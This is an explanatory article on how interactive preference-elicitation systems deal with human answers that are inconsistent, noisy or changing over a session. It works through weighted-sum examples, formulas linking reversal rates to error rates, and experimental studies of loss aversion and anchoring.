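# Noisy, inconsistent and changing preferences in interactive elicitation

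## What interactive elicitation records, and why two answers can disagree

Interactive preference elicitation helps a person choose among many options when that person cannot say in advance exactly what they want. A computer system shows a few options, asks a question about them, estimates from the answer what the person cares about, and uses the estimate to decide what to show next. The method suits decisions with conflicting objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operators want to store water for the irrigation season and also to prevent floods, although storing more water raises the flood risk. The person who has to settle such a trade-off is the *decision maker*, or user.

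The system observes only the decision maker's answers, not the wishes behind them, and sometimes two answers disagree. What a disagreement means depends on what an answer can reveal about those wishes.

### Scores, weights and three policies

An option's *objective vector* is the list of scores it gets, one for each objective. The running example has two objectives, speed and safety, a pair that Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, mention as a typical conflict in autonomous driving. Three policies, meaning three ways of driving the same car, have the following scores, with speed first and higher numbers better:

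A = (9, 3), B = (6, 6), C = (3, 8)

An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) defines optimality this way. All three policies are Pareto-optimal, but a policy scoring (5, 5) would not be, because B scores higher on both objectives. The *ideal point*, (9, 8), combines the best score on each objective, and no policy reaches it. The *nadir point*, (3, 3), combines the worst score on each objective among the Pareto-optimal options.

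Pareto-optimality discards bad options and goes no further. To rank A against C, the system needs a *utility function*, a rule that turns an objective vector into one number measuring how much the decision maker likes it. The common choice is a weighted sum, as in *IMO³* (2022), where a designer's weights set the trade-off among objectives. Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on safety. Then:

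u(A) = 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

u(B) = 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

u(C) = 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

Comparing these in pairs gives the weights at which each preference reverses. A beats B when 3 + 6w is more than 6, which means w is above 0.50. A beats C when w is above 5/11, about 0.455, and B beats C when w is above 0.40.

| Weight on speed | Order of the policies, best first |
|---|---|
| below 0.40 | C, B, A |
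| 0.40 to 0.455 | B, C, A |
| 0.455 to 0.50 | B, A, C |
| above 0.50 | A, B, C |

So B is best only when the weight is between 0.40 and 0.50, and it is never worst. If someone ranks both A and C above B, no weight is consistent with that ranking.

Weighted sums are popular partly because they are convenient. According to *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025), the programs that search large sets of combinations often cannot handle non-linear functions, so work on those problems uses linear ones. Learning a person's preferences then means estimating one weight per objective.

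### The loop in interactive optimization

Interactive optimization deals with problems that have too many Pareto-optimal options to list. Miettinen and colleagues describe a typical method in six steps. The system (1) calculates and shows the ideal and nadir points, (2) shows one Pareto-optimal option as a start, (3) asks the decision maker for some statement of preference, (4) generates one or more new Pareto-optimal options to match, and (5) if there are several, asks for the best so far. The decision maker then (6) stops or goes back to step 3.

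One way to state a preference is to give a *reference point*, the scores that the decision maker would like to reach. Someone who asks for (8, 7) wants more than any of the three policies offers. A rule that minimizes the largest shortfall would return B, which falls 2 short on speed and 1 short on safety. From that answer, the person learns something about what is available.

*QUIVER* (2026) includes a question in which the decision maker adjusts one score until two options seem equally good. If someone says that B would need two more points of safety to match A, then 3 + 6w must equal 8 − 2w, so w is 0.625. This question gives more information than a plain choice between two options, but it is harder to answer. The plain choice is the most common kind of *query* (one question put to the decision maker), and an answer of "A over B" shows only that w is above 0.50.

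With three options, inequalities are enough to find the best one. Suppose the system starts with every value of w from 0 to 1 possible and asks the user to choose between A and B. If the answer is A, it rules out all weights below 0.50. A is best at every remaining weight, so the session can end. If the answer is B, it rules out the weights above 0.50, and one more query, B against C, identifies the best option.

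This efficiency depends on the answers being right. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) explicitly assumes that one true utility function exists and that no error enters when the person responds or when the modeler records the response. Work on interactive optimization has often made weaker assumptions about people's answers. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011) assumes that preference information is partial and perhaps flawed. *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014) aims to guide the search and help preferences develop, so a method should be able to handle inconsistent statements.

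To handle answers that disagree, the system can keep all the weights and assign them probabilities instead of deleting some. These probabilities form a *posterior*, which gives how likely each possible utility function is after the answers so far. The answer "A over B" then shifts probability towards weights above 0.50 but leaves some on weights below it. The size of the shift depends on a *response model*, a formula for how likely a person with given weights is to give each answer.

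### When the options are policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. What it learns is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With several objectives, the reward after each action is itself a list of numbers, r. Hayes and colleagues define the value of a policy as the expected sum of those lists, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

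V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The result is an objective vector, with one entry per objective. A person can compare two policies by their vectors as they would compare any two options. In the example, A's 9 and 3 are averages over many trips.

Hayes and colleagues distinguish several ways of involving the decision maker. In the "decision support" scenario, the system first computes a *coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every utility function of the assumed kind, and the decision maker then selects from it. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) presents a query loop for this selection stage. In the "interactive decision support" scenario, the system learns about its environment and the user's preferences at the same time.

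*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem in its simplest form. A user whose weights on the objectives are unknown sees two policies and names the better one, and the algorithm must find a nearly optimal policy from such answers. The number of queries it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

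As in optimization, some of the theory depends on assumptions about the answers. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes they are consistent and transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), but acknowledges that this may not hold in practice.

### Question 3 and question 12

Suppose a session has a dozen queries. The user prefers A to B at question 3, but prefers B to A when the same pair comes up again at question 12. A different answer to the same query is a *reversal*. Reversals can occur even when no one planned to test for them. In the ranking interface of Zintgraf and colleagues, for example, users may rearrange options they have already ranked, so a pair can swap places as the list grows.

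A system that deletes weights can go no further after these two answers. The answer to question 3 removed every weight below 0.50, and the answer to question 12 removes every weight above it. This leaves at most the single value 0.50, where the two policies tie. The user could have given the two answers for four quite different reasons.

The user may have answered one query by mistake. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, attribute such errors to limited attention, mood, or a misperceived query. If so, the user's weight did not change, and one answer failed to reflect it. The system should then keep both answers, as Zintgraf and colleagues do, trust each less, and ask more questions. It could repeat the pair or ask about A and C, which tests the weight against a different threshold.

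A user who picks B by mistake loses u(A) − u(B) = 6w − 3 points of utility, which is 0.12 at a weight of 0.52 and 1.8 at 0.80. The usual response models assume that slips become more frequent as this difference shrinks. If those models are right, most slips should lose the user little utility.

Or the user may have changed their mind. By question 12 they have answered eight other queries, and they may have noticed that safety scores range from 3 to 8 and that A has the lowest. Miettinen and colleagues regard this as a normal part of the process, in which people learn how the objectives depend on one another and what they themselves prefer, and their preferences evolve. *Preference drift* is a real change over time in the utility function behind the answers.

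Suppose the user's weight on speed was 0.60 at question 3 and is 0.45 now. Both answers were correct when the user gave them. A system that treats the disagreement as noise and averages the two weights gets 0.525 and recommends A, which the user no longer wants. The system should instead discount the early answers, including those to questions 1 and 2, even though no later answer has contradicted them. It should then ask the user to compare B and C, because either could be the best option at a weight below 0.50. If a coverage set already exists, the system can switch to another policy without training a new one, which Hayes and colleagues consider a main advantage of the multi-objective approach.

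Belton, Branke and colleagues, in *Interactive multiobjective optimization from a learning perspective*, separate what the decision maker learns from what the model learns. If the decision maker's preferences drift as they learn, part of what the model has learned goes out of date. But a decision maker can also learn without their preferences changing. In *ParetoChat* (2026), each simulated decision maker has a fixed preference function that it discovers by trying solutions, and is instructed to explore the whole range first and then concentrate on the promising region. A person like that would also give better answers later, even though their utility function had not changed, so here too the system should give more weight to later answers.

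The way a question was presented may have produced the answer. For example, question 3 may have listed speed first and followed a run of very slow policies, while question 12 listed safety first. If those differences determined the choice, neither answer is good evidence of a weight the user already held. *Anchoring*, the influence of a starting value or first option on later judgements, is one such effect. Zintgraf and colleagues show users only achievable options, partly because unachievable ones could bias them and raise unrealistic expectations.

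A preference formed while answering is a *constructed preference*. More queries in the same format do harm in this case. If every screen puts speed first, fifty answers may agree, and the system will assign high confidence to a weight that comes from the screen layout. It should instead change the questions, by showing A and B in the opposite order or by starting again from a different option. Researchers disagree about how many of the preferences that such systems record are constructed.

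Finally, the system's utility function may have the wrong form. The user follows a steady rule and answers without error, but no weighted sum of speed and safety can express the rule. In the simplest case, the rule is a fixed function of the two scores, possibly a curved one. The user then gives the same answer to the same pair every time, so there is no reversal, but the answers can still form a *contradiction*, a set of statements that no utility function of the assumed kind can satisfy together.

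Suppose B's safety score is 5 instead of 6, so that B is (6, 5), and a user judges each policy by its worse score. A and C both get 3 and the new B gets 5, so this user prefers B to either. Under a weighted sum, the new B is worth 5 + w, which beats A only when w is below 0.40 and beats C only when w is above 0.50. No w meets both conditions, so a system that assumes a weighted sum treats the user's two answers as contradictory, even though both are sensible.

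The new B is still Pareto-optimal, but it lies outside the *convex hull*, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. A car that tossed a coin between A and C before each trip would average (6, 5.5), which beats B and satisfies a user who cares about averages. But a user who applies the same rule to each trip would get a score of 3 every time and should refuse the coin. Hayes and colleagues treat this as a choice the designer has to make, between the utility of average results and the average utility of single results. These two quantities are equal under a weighted sum, so a system built on weighted sums cannot represent the difference.

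For a true reversal, the user's rule has to depend on something that the formula leaves out. This could be the *current option*, from which the user judges gains and losses. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) uses a theory of this type, cumulative prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a baseline and also distort probabilities. Suppose a user weighs speed and safety equally but counts every loss double. If A is the current option, moving to B gains 3 points of safety and loses 3 of speed, which count as 6, so the user stays with A. If B is the current option, moving to A gains 3 points of speed and loses 3 of safety, so the same rule leads the user to stay with B.

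Chen and Liu name two common sources of inconsistent choices, response error and utility that varies with the situation. For example, a user who cares more about safety in the rain will appear inconsistent if the system doesn't record the weather.

The remedy is to add whatever the formula is missing, such as the current option or the weather. Asking more questions under the old formula can make the estimate worse. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person who distorts probabilities but answers without error, while the modeler assumes no distortion. From about forty queries on, the method excluded the person's true value function.

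This explanation overlaps with an effect of the question, because the order of the queries often determines which option is current. The difference is whether the answers follow a stable rule that a better formula could capture.

In all four cases the session log holds the same two entries, A at question 3 and B at question 12, so a designer cannot tell from the reversal alone what caused it. Any fixed policy for handling reversals will therefore mishandle some of them. When the user has changed their mind, a system that treats every reversal as a slip will keep recommending what they wanted an hour ago. If the system instead treats every reversal as a change of mind, one careless click at question 12 will make it discard eleven good answers.

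## How consistent people are, and how to measure it

The number of times a person reverses an answer in a session shows how far to trust any single answer, although one reversal does not reveal its cause. A system can count reversals by deliberately repeating some queries. Two other kinds of test question detect faults that repeated queries do not.

Repeating a query measures consistency best after a delay and in a changed layout. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two AI replies were, then showed some pairs again after a substantial delay with the replies in reverse order. If a pair came back in the same order, a person who always clicks on the left-hand option would look perfectly consistent.

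The next test is a pair in which one option is better on everything. B, which scores (6, 6), beats a policy scoring (5, 5) at every possible weight, so a user who picks the (5, 5) policy has made an error. The similarity study used pairs of identical replies for the same purpose, and in its second round raters gave the top score in 15 of the 16 such judgements. These questions catch people who have stopped reading or misunderstood the task. But they are easy, and someone who passes them all may still often make errors when choosing between A and B, which are close.

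The third kind is a triple, in which the system asks about A and B, B and C, and A and C, and looks for a cycle. Suppose a user picks the safer of two policies unless their safety scores are within 3 points of each other, in which case the user picks the faster one. A is the fastest and least safe policy, and C is the slowest and safest. The safety scores of A and B differ by 3 and those of B and C by 2, so the user prefers A to B and B to C. But the scores of A and C differ by 5, so the user prefers C to A. The user would give the same answers every time, so repeated queries would show no reversals, but no utility function fits all three answers.

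Psychologists call such a rule a lexicographic semiorder. If a cycle comes from a rule like this rather than from slips, the same threshold should predict cycles among other options too. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, checked this in three experiments on choices between gambles, using sets of gambles that shared some of their values.

### From reversals to an error rate

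Suppose a user truly prefers A to B and gives the wrong answer with probability e each time the system asks. The system asks twice. The two answers differ if the user is wrong and then right, which has probability e(1 − e), or right and then wrong, which has probability (1 − e)e. The reversal rate r is the sum:

r = 2e(1 − e)

A person with an error rate of 0.10 will contradict themselves on 18% of repeated pairs (r = 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18). Their two answers agree on the other 82%, made up of 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong.

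A designer observes r and wants e, so the useful form is the inverse:

e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The same reasoning gives the rate of cycles. If the true order is A, B, C and errors are independent, a cycle appears when only the answer on A and C is wrong, or when only that answer is right. These cases have probabilities e(1 − e)² and e²(1 − e), which sum to e(1 − e). That is half the reversal rate, or 0.09 at an error rate of 0.10. A triple therefore detects fewer slips than a repeat, even though it takes more questions, and is mainly useful for finding steady rules like the one above.

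The formula for r assumes that the user has a strict preference, that it stays the same between the two askings, that the second answer does not depend on the first, and that the chance of a slip is the same each time. If the user is indifferent and picks at random, r is 0.50, but neither answer is an error. If the user's preference changes between the two askings, r rises even if they never slip. Repeating questions at several different delays helps separate changes in preference from slips, as a later section explains.

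A user who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it, right or wrong, will look more reliable than they are. However, some evidence suggests that people remember these answers poorly. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI replies, and in 200 trials the researchers swapped the recorded choice for the reply the person had rejected. Participants noticed only 9.0% of the swaps, although some of them then gave reasons that fitted their original choice. A screen asking "You chose A, is that right?" is therefore a poor substitute for repeating the comparison, because people will often confirm a choice they did not make.

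Error rates also differ between queries, which lowers the reversal rate r. If a user makes no errors on half of the pairs and errs 20% of the time on the other half, the average error rate is 0.10, but the reversal rate is 0.16, not the 0.18 expected if the error rate were 0.10 on every pair. The inverse formula then gives an error rate of about 0.09.

The larger problem in practice is that a session of a dozen queries has room for perhaps three repeats. A user with an error rate of 0.10 gets through three repeats without a reversal 55% of the time, so a record without reversals is weak evidence that the user is consistent. It makes more sense to estimate a typical error rate from a pilot group and adjust it only slightly based on each user's record.

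### Washing machines and homes in Helsinki

The classic evidence on consistency inside an interactive method comes from *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making* (Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius, 1990). In the study, 72 management students used a program called VIMDA to solve two problems. In one, they chose among 33 washing machines by price, washing time and electricity use. In the other, they chose among 43 real homes from a Helsinki newspaper by price, location, area, number of rooms and condition.

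Every student began the washing machine problem at machine 14. The student entered a reference point, and the program moved from the current machine towards it, plotting the Pareto-optimal machines it met along the way. The student picked the best one on the screen, which became the current machine, and then either set a new reference point or stopped. The program assumed only that students prefer better scores and never used earlier answers to rule machines out, so students could contradict themselves.

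In the washing machine problem, 32% of the students reversed an earlier choice at least once, and in the home problem 18% did. One student's first screen showed seven machines, including number 7 ($473, 65 minutes, 1.6 kWh) and number 32 ($395, 76 minutes, 1.5 kWh). The student picked number 7. The next screen showed four machines, including both of these, and the student picked number 32.

In almost all of the cycles, a student passed over an option and later chose it. The students also stopped quickly, after an average of 1.9 rounds for the washing machines and 2.3 for the homes. In 1990 the authors called this rapid convergence. Wallenius (2018), in *Behavioral Issues in Multiple Criteria Decision Making*, a lecture on this line of research, lists it as an anomaly and calls it premature stopping.

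Careless students do not seem to explain the cycles. Only six of the students who cycled on the washing machines also cycled on the homes, and chance alone would give about four, so there was no group of students who cycled habitually. Two of the authors at first suspected that the students had not taken the task seriously, but when they tried the program themselves, they cycled too.

The cycles may not reflect inconsistent preferences. The students' choices of machine in the early rounds were not binding, so they may have been exploring. The authors doubt this, because two rounds leave little room for exploring. A student may also have been indifferent between numbers 7 and 32 and had to pick one. The authors do not rule this out. They did not tell the students about their cycles or ask whether they wanted to revise a choice.

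The 32% is a percentage of students, not of answers, and the students chose from a changing set of options instead of answering the same question twice. It is therefore not a reversal rate as defined by the formula above.

### Judging from the current option

Korhonen and his co-authors explain both findings with *reference-dependent value*, in which a person judges each objective separately, as a gain or loss from the current option. *Loss aversion* means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Both ideas come from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed for choices under risk.

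Suppose a person has one of two options, (2, 1) or (1, 2), and counts losses double. Switching to the other gains 1 on one attribute and loses 1 on the other, for a net value of 1 − 2 = −1, so the person keeps whichever option they have, like the user who kept either A or B. The same happens for any loss multiplier above 1, because the net value of switching is 1 minus the multiplier.

With the three driving policies, users who weigh speed and safety unequally can also show this effect. Suppose the user puts weight w on speed and still counts losses double. Moving from A to B gains 3 points of safety and loses 3 of speed, so the user moves only if 3(1 − w) is more than 6w, which means w is below 0.33. Moving from C to B gains 3 points of speed and loses 2 of safety, so the user moves only if 3w is more than 4(1 − w), which means w is above 0.57. Checking the other moves the same way shows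 that a user with any weight between 0.33 and 0.57 stays with whichever of the three policies they start from. A user with a weight of 0.45 should choose B under a weighted sum, but if the session starts at A, they keep A and the system infers that their weight is above 0.50.

This explains why users stop early, and it makes stopping weak evidence that they have found the best option. The paper therefore recommends using several starting points.

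Loss aversion alone does not account for cycles. If gains and losses count in proportion to their size, a person accepts a move only when the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses by a margin. Every accepted move therefore raises the weighted sum, and a series of such moves can never return to its start. To get a cycle, the authors added a curve. In their example, differences on the first objective count in proportion to size, differences on the second count by their square root, and losses count 1.075 times as much as gains. Among the options P = (0, 1.5), Q = (1.1, 0.5) and R = (0.6, 1.0), the moves have these values:

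P to Q: 1.1 − 1.075 × √1.0 = 0.03

Q to R: √0.5 − 1.075 × 0.5 = 0.17

R to P: √0.5 − 1.075 × 0.6 = 0.06

All three are positive, so the person can cycle indefinitely. The square root makes two small steps on the second objective count for more than one large step of the same total length. Stronger loss aversion ends the cycle, and with a multiplier above 1.5 the person stays wherever they start. So the theory can explain early stopping only if loss aversion is strong, and cycles only if it is weak.

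The account fitted 39 of the 45 students who had gone through enough rounds of the home problem to be tested. For each of the 39, some set of weights on gains and losses, with losses counting at least as much as gains, fitted the choices. A plain weighted sum was enough for 19 of them. This is an easy test to pass, because most students had made only two or three choices, and each chosen home was compared only with the previous current one, not with the other homes on the same screen.

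A stricter test on the student who switched between washing machines 7 and 32 goes against the simple version of the theory. Machine 32 costs $78 less than machine 7 and uses 0.1 kWh less, but takes 11 minutes longer. Both are cheaper and slower than machine 14 and use more electricity. With machine 14 as the reference point, the student should choose 7 only if the 11 minutes count for more than the $78 and the 0.1 kWh together. With machine 7 as the reference point, the student should choose 32 only if the 11 minutes count for less than those two savings. But the 0.1 kWh is a smaller loss in the first comparison and a gain in the second, so under loss aversion it should count for less in the second. Without a curved rule, no set of weights fits both choices. The student may have used such a rule, been indifferent or made a mistake.

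### How well a weighted sum predicts

In the same experiment, 12 of the 22 Pareto-optimal washing machines lay outside the convex hull, so no choice of weights made them the best option. Yet 42 of the 72 students chose one of these 12, which suggests that a system based on weighted sums would predict their choices badly. With the homes, only 4 of 71 final choices were of this kind.

It predicts rather well, according to Korhonen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2012), in *Can a linear value function explain choices?*. Subjects made 20 pairwise choices between options with two criteria. The researchers used the first ten to fit a weighted sum and the other ten to test it. Their method looks for the weights that make the smallest margin of victory, ε, as large as possible:

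maximize ε, subject to u(chosen) − u(rejected) ≥ ε for every answer

If the best ε is positive, some weights agree with every answer, and the subject counts as consistent with a weighted sum. If it is negative, the answers contradict each other, but the method still returns weights.

The returned weights are a compromise, and the best policy under them can be the one the user's answers put last. Suppose a user prefers A to B and C to A, which puts B last. The margins for these answers are 6w − 3 and 5 − 11w, and the smaller of them is largest at w = 0.47, where both are −0.18. At that weight, B is the best policy.

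Wallenius reports that in the test, the fitted weights predicted a choice correctly with probability 0.88 for consistent subjects and 0.81 for the others. Guessing would give 0.50. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but that does not prove the groups are equally predictable.

Slips could explain why the groups differ so little. A person with a linear utility function who has a 10% chance of erring on each answer has only a 35% chance of answering ten questions without an error. Some errors cause no contradiction because a different set of weights still fits all the answers, but many people with linear preferences would still end up in the inconsistent group. A contradiction in the first ten answers is therefore poor evidence that a person's utility function is curved.

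Removing two choices, which Wallenius calls "the trouble makers", made 85% of cases consistent with a weighted sum. The published article makes the more cautious claim that a majority became consistent after a suitable removal of 10% of the responses, or two out of twenty. An error rate of 0.10 would produce two errors in twenty answers on average. But the researchers removed these choices because they did not fit, and removing the worst-fitting answers will improve the fit of almost any model. The result shows that the contradictions came from a few answers per person, which could be slips or could be places where a mild curve in the utility function matters.

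*Road to robust prediction of choices in deterministic MCDM* (Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius, 2017), a follow-up, used a more realistic task. Students compared apartments by size, rent, and travel time to the university and to a hobby of their choice, again with ten choices to fit and ten to test. A weighted sum with fitted weights predicted better than the four alternatives, which included equal weights and weights based on judgements of each criterion's importance. Consistent and inconsistent subjects differed by only 0.1 in how often the prediction was right.

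These results are consistent with those for the washing machines, because predicting a choice between two options is easier than finding the best of 22. A weighted sum can predict 88% of pairwise choices correctly and still never rank a particular washing machine first. It is reasonable for choosing the next question, but a system that uses it to remove options from the final list could remove the one the user wants.

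### Reversal rates from repeated choices

Economists have long repeated questions to measure noise. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) asked people the same 100 pairwise questions on two separate occasions to compare several theories of choice under risk. A design like this gives each person 100 chances to reverse. If a person's true reversal rate is 0.18, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Three repeats in a short session cannot give that precision.

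Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, combined all three kinds of check in one experiment. Their 308 subjects in the UK and Germany chose from 15 menus of two to four lotteries with money prizes, and saw each menu five times. In two of the pairs, one lottery was better in every respect, and five triples tested for cycles. Subjects could postpone a choice for a small fee, so nobody had to pick between options they could not compare, and the researchers played out one decision for real money.

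Subjects became more consistent and decided faster with practice, although they received no feedback. In the last round, 57.5% of them made choices that fitted a strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first round. If the error rate falls from e₁ to e₂ between two askings, the reversal rate is e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁). For a fall from 0.20 to 0.10, the reversal rate is 0.26, and the inverse formula then returns an error rate of about 0.15, which is too low for the first answer and too high for the second.

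The share of people who are perfectly consistent is a harsh measure, because someone who slips on 5% of menus gets through a round of 15 without a slip only 46% of the time. Indifference also complicates the count, since people who are indifferent between two options can switch between them without being inconsistent. When Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed for indifference, about a quarter of subjects were consistent through all 75 decisions, and about half of these were indifferent between at least two lotteries. But any reversal can be explained as indifference after the fact. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak, whom the paper quotes, warned in 1959 that doing so would make indifference "all-pervasive".

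*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly measured how often people reverse their judgments of AI outputs. Participants compared two replies to a question they had previously asked a chatbot, where only one reply drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, so 32% of the preferences did not repeat. Applying the inverse formula to these figures gives the last column of the table.

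| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Share repeated | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.15 |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.29 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.20 |

The implied error rates are probably too high. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts here as not repeating their answer, although they did not reverse it, and some participants may have changed their minds over the three days. With only ten people, the 68% could also easily be off by ten points. Still, the gap between strong and weak preferences is what one would expect if people slip more often when options are close, and it suggests that a system should ask how strong a preference is.

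The researchers responded by testing their model of user preferences only on the "much better" answers, where it predicted 72.8% of choices. People repeated 73.9% of these answers, but that is not the upper limit on the model's accuracy, because a repeat can differ through an error in either answer, while a prediction is checked against only one noisy answer. If the implied error rate of 0.15 is right, a perfect model would agree with about 85% of the answers, so the model could still improve.

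There is less data on consistency over longer gaps. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The figure can't be converted into a reversal rate because it comes from one annotator using a rating scale.

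*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines existing data from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on human judgements of their outputs. The researchers searched two public collections of these judgements for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that such gaps are routine for the typical annotator and do not come from a few unreliable people. The method doesn't require asking people new questions, but a person who scores two similar prompts differently may be reacting to a real difference that the similarity measure missed.

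## Choosing the first options to show

The first option shown in a session can influence which one the user settles on. Repeating queries will not reveal this effect, because a user who settled on policy A only because the session began with it may go on choosing A every time.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' member states were African. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 typically guessed 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 typically guessed 45%. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number they see and adjust it too little. Chapman and Johnson proposed instead that an anchor brings to mind the features it shares with the thing being judged and makes the other features harder to think of. On that account, a user who sees A first will think more readily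 about short journeys than about near misses, so the designer should show an option that brings near misses to mind.

### A fixed start and a free search

*The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (Buchanan and Corner, 1997) tested for anchoring in two interactive methods. Students worked on a production-scheduling problem with three objectives and a continuous range of options. Buchanan and Corner adapted the problem from *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization* (Wallenius, 1975), in which business students and managers planned production, inventory and labour for a fictitious company.

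The Zionts-Wallenius method starts from a fixed option. The user picks a direction in which to improve it, the system moves there, and this repeats until no direction appeals to the user. In the driving example, a session that starts at A would offer 3 points of safety for 3 points of speed, and a user who declines that and every other exchange finishes at A. In the free-search method, users explore the options directly, with no fixed start.

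Buchanan and Corner expected the more structured method to produce more anchoring. The starting point anchored subjects in the Zionts-Wallenius method, but its effect in the free-search method was not statistically significant.

The experiment is weaker evidence than later citations suggest. Finding a significant effect in one method but not the other does not show that the methods differ, because the second effect could be real but too small to detect. The methods also differ in more than their starting points. In the Zionts-Wallenius method, people consider exchanges away from a current option, so loss aversion could produce the same result.

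The measure of anchoring is also a problem. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) explain in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* that it was the straight-line distance subjects had moved from their starting solution. From A to B, that distance is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. The starting solution came from weights based on a rank order of the objectives. If the subjects supplied the rankings themselves, a short distance could mean that they started close to their preferred solution. A cleaner design uses one method, assigns people to different starts at random and compares where they finish.

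### Where people put the middle of a scale

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) used a design of this type in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* to study midvalue splitting, a procedure for measuring how much a person values each score on an objective. In a weighted sum, every extra point of speed is worth the same. Decision analysts often drop that assumption and draw a curve of value against score, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best.

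To find the speed score worth 0.5 on a range from 3 to 9, the analyst might first ask whether going from 3 to 6 is worth as much as going from 6 to 9. If it isn't, the analyst replaces 6 with other scores until the two steps are worth the same. Repeating this on each side of that score gives the scores worth 0.25 and 0.75. As a final check, the analyst asks whether going from the 0.25 score to the 0.5 score is worth as much as going from the 0.5 score to the 0.75 score. A user can pass this check even if all three answers have shifted in the same direction.

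The participants, recruited online in six European countries, imagined renting an apartment and weighed its monthly rent (700 to 1,500 euros) against its distance from work (5 to 20 km). Sun and colleagues randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups answered questions about two proposed values and then named their own midvalue, and the fifth group named a midvalue without seeing any proposed values. In the table, a midvalue of 0 is the lowest rent or distance and 1 is the highest.

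| Group | Proposed rents (euros) | Midvalue for rent | Midvalue for distance | Value of the test apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 860, then 1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| No proposal | none | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 860, then 1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 1,340, then 860 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| High | 1,340, then 1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The low and high groups differ by 0.07 on rent, which is 56 euros over the full range, and by 0.05 on distance. Both differences are statistically significant and moderate compared with the spread between individuals (0.59 and 0.42 standard deviations).

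A shift of 0.07 in the curve for speed could change which option is recommended. Suppose the score worth 0.5 was 5.52 after a low start and 5.94 after a high one. With straight lines between the known points, B's speed of 6 is worth 0.57 after the low start and 0.51 after the high one. If the value of safety rises evenly between scores of 3 and 8, A overtakes B when the full range of speed has a weight of 0.58 after the low start and 0.55 after the high one. Users with weights between 0.55 and 0.58 would get different recommendations depending on where the analyst began.

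Sun and colleagues conclude that both remedies, proposing no value and proposing one from each end, reduced the bias. The results for rent support this in part. All three remedy groups fell between the low and high groups and did not differ significantly from one another. But the groups that saw both ends fell about halfway between the low and high groups, as if the two anchors had been averaged. This corrects the bias only if people's real midvalue is also halfway. The group without a proposal gave a midvalue of 0.43, close to the low group's. The low group's second proposal, 1,020 euros, is at 0.40 on the scale, near this unprompted value, so it could bias answers only a little.

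For distance, the groups that saw both ends had values no higher than the low group's, and an overall comparison of the five groups was not quite significant (p = 0.053). The paper still counts the remedies as effective for distance, based on pairwise comparisons with the high group.

The last column of the table gives a rough check against the participants' own statements. Before the procedure began, each participant had adjusted apartments until three of them seemed equally good, and the researchers had set the ranges so that rent and distance carried equal weight. An accurate pair of curves should therefore value the third apartment, the test apartment, at 0.5. All five groups were significantly above that. The high group was furthest away, and 82% of its members overvalued the apartment. The low group, where 51% did, was closer to 0.5 than any of the groups that received a remedy. So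 the experiment is good evidence that a one-sided start can distort a valuation, but weaker evidence that the remedies bring people nearer to what they want.

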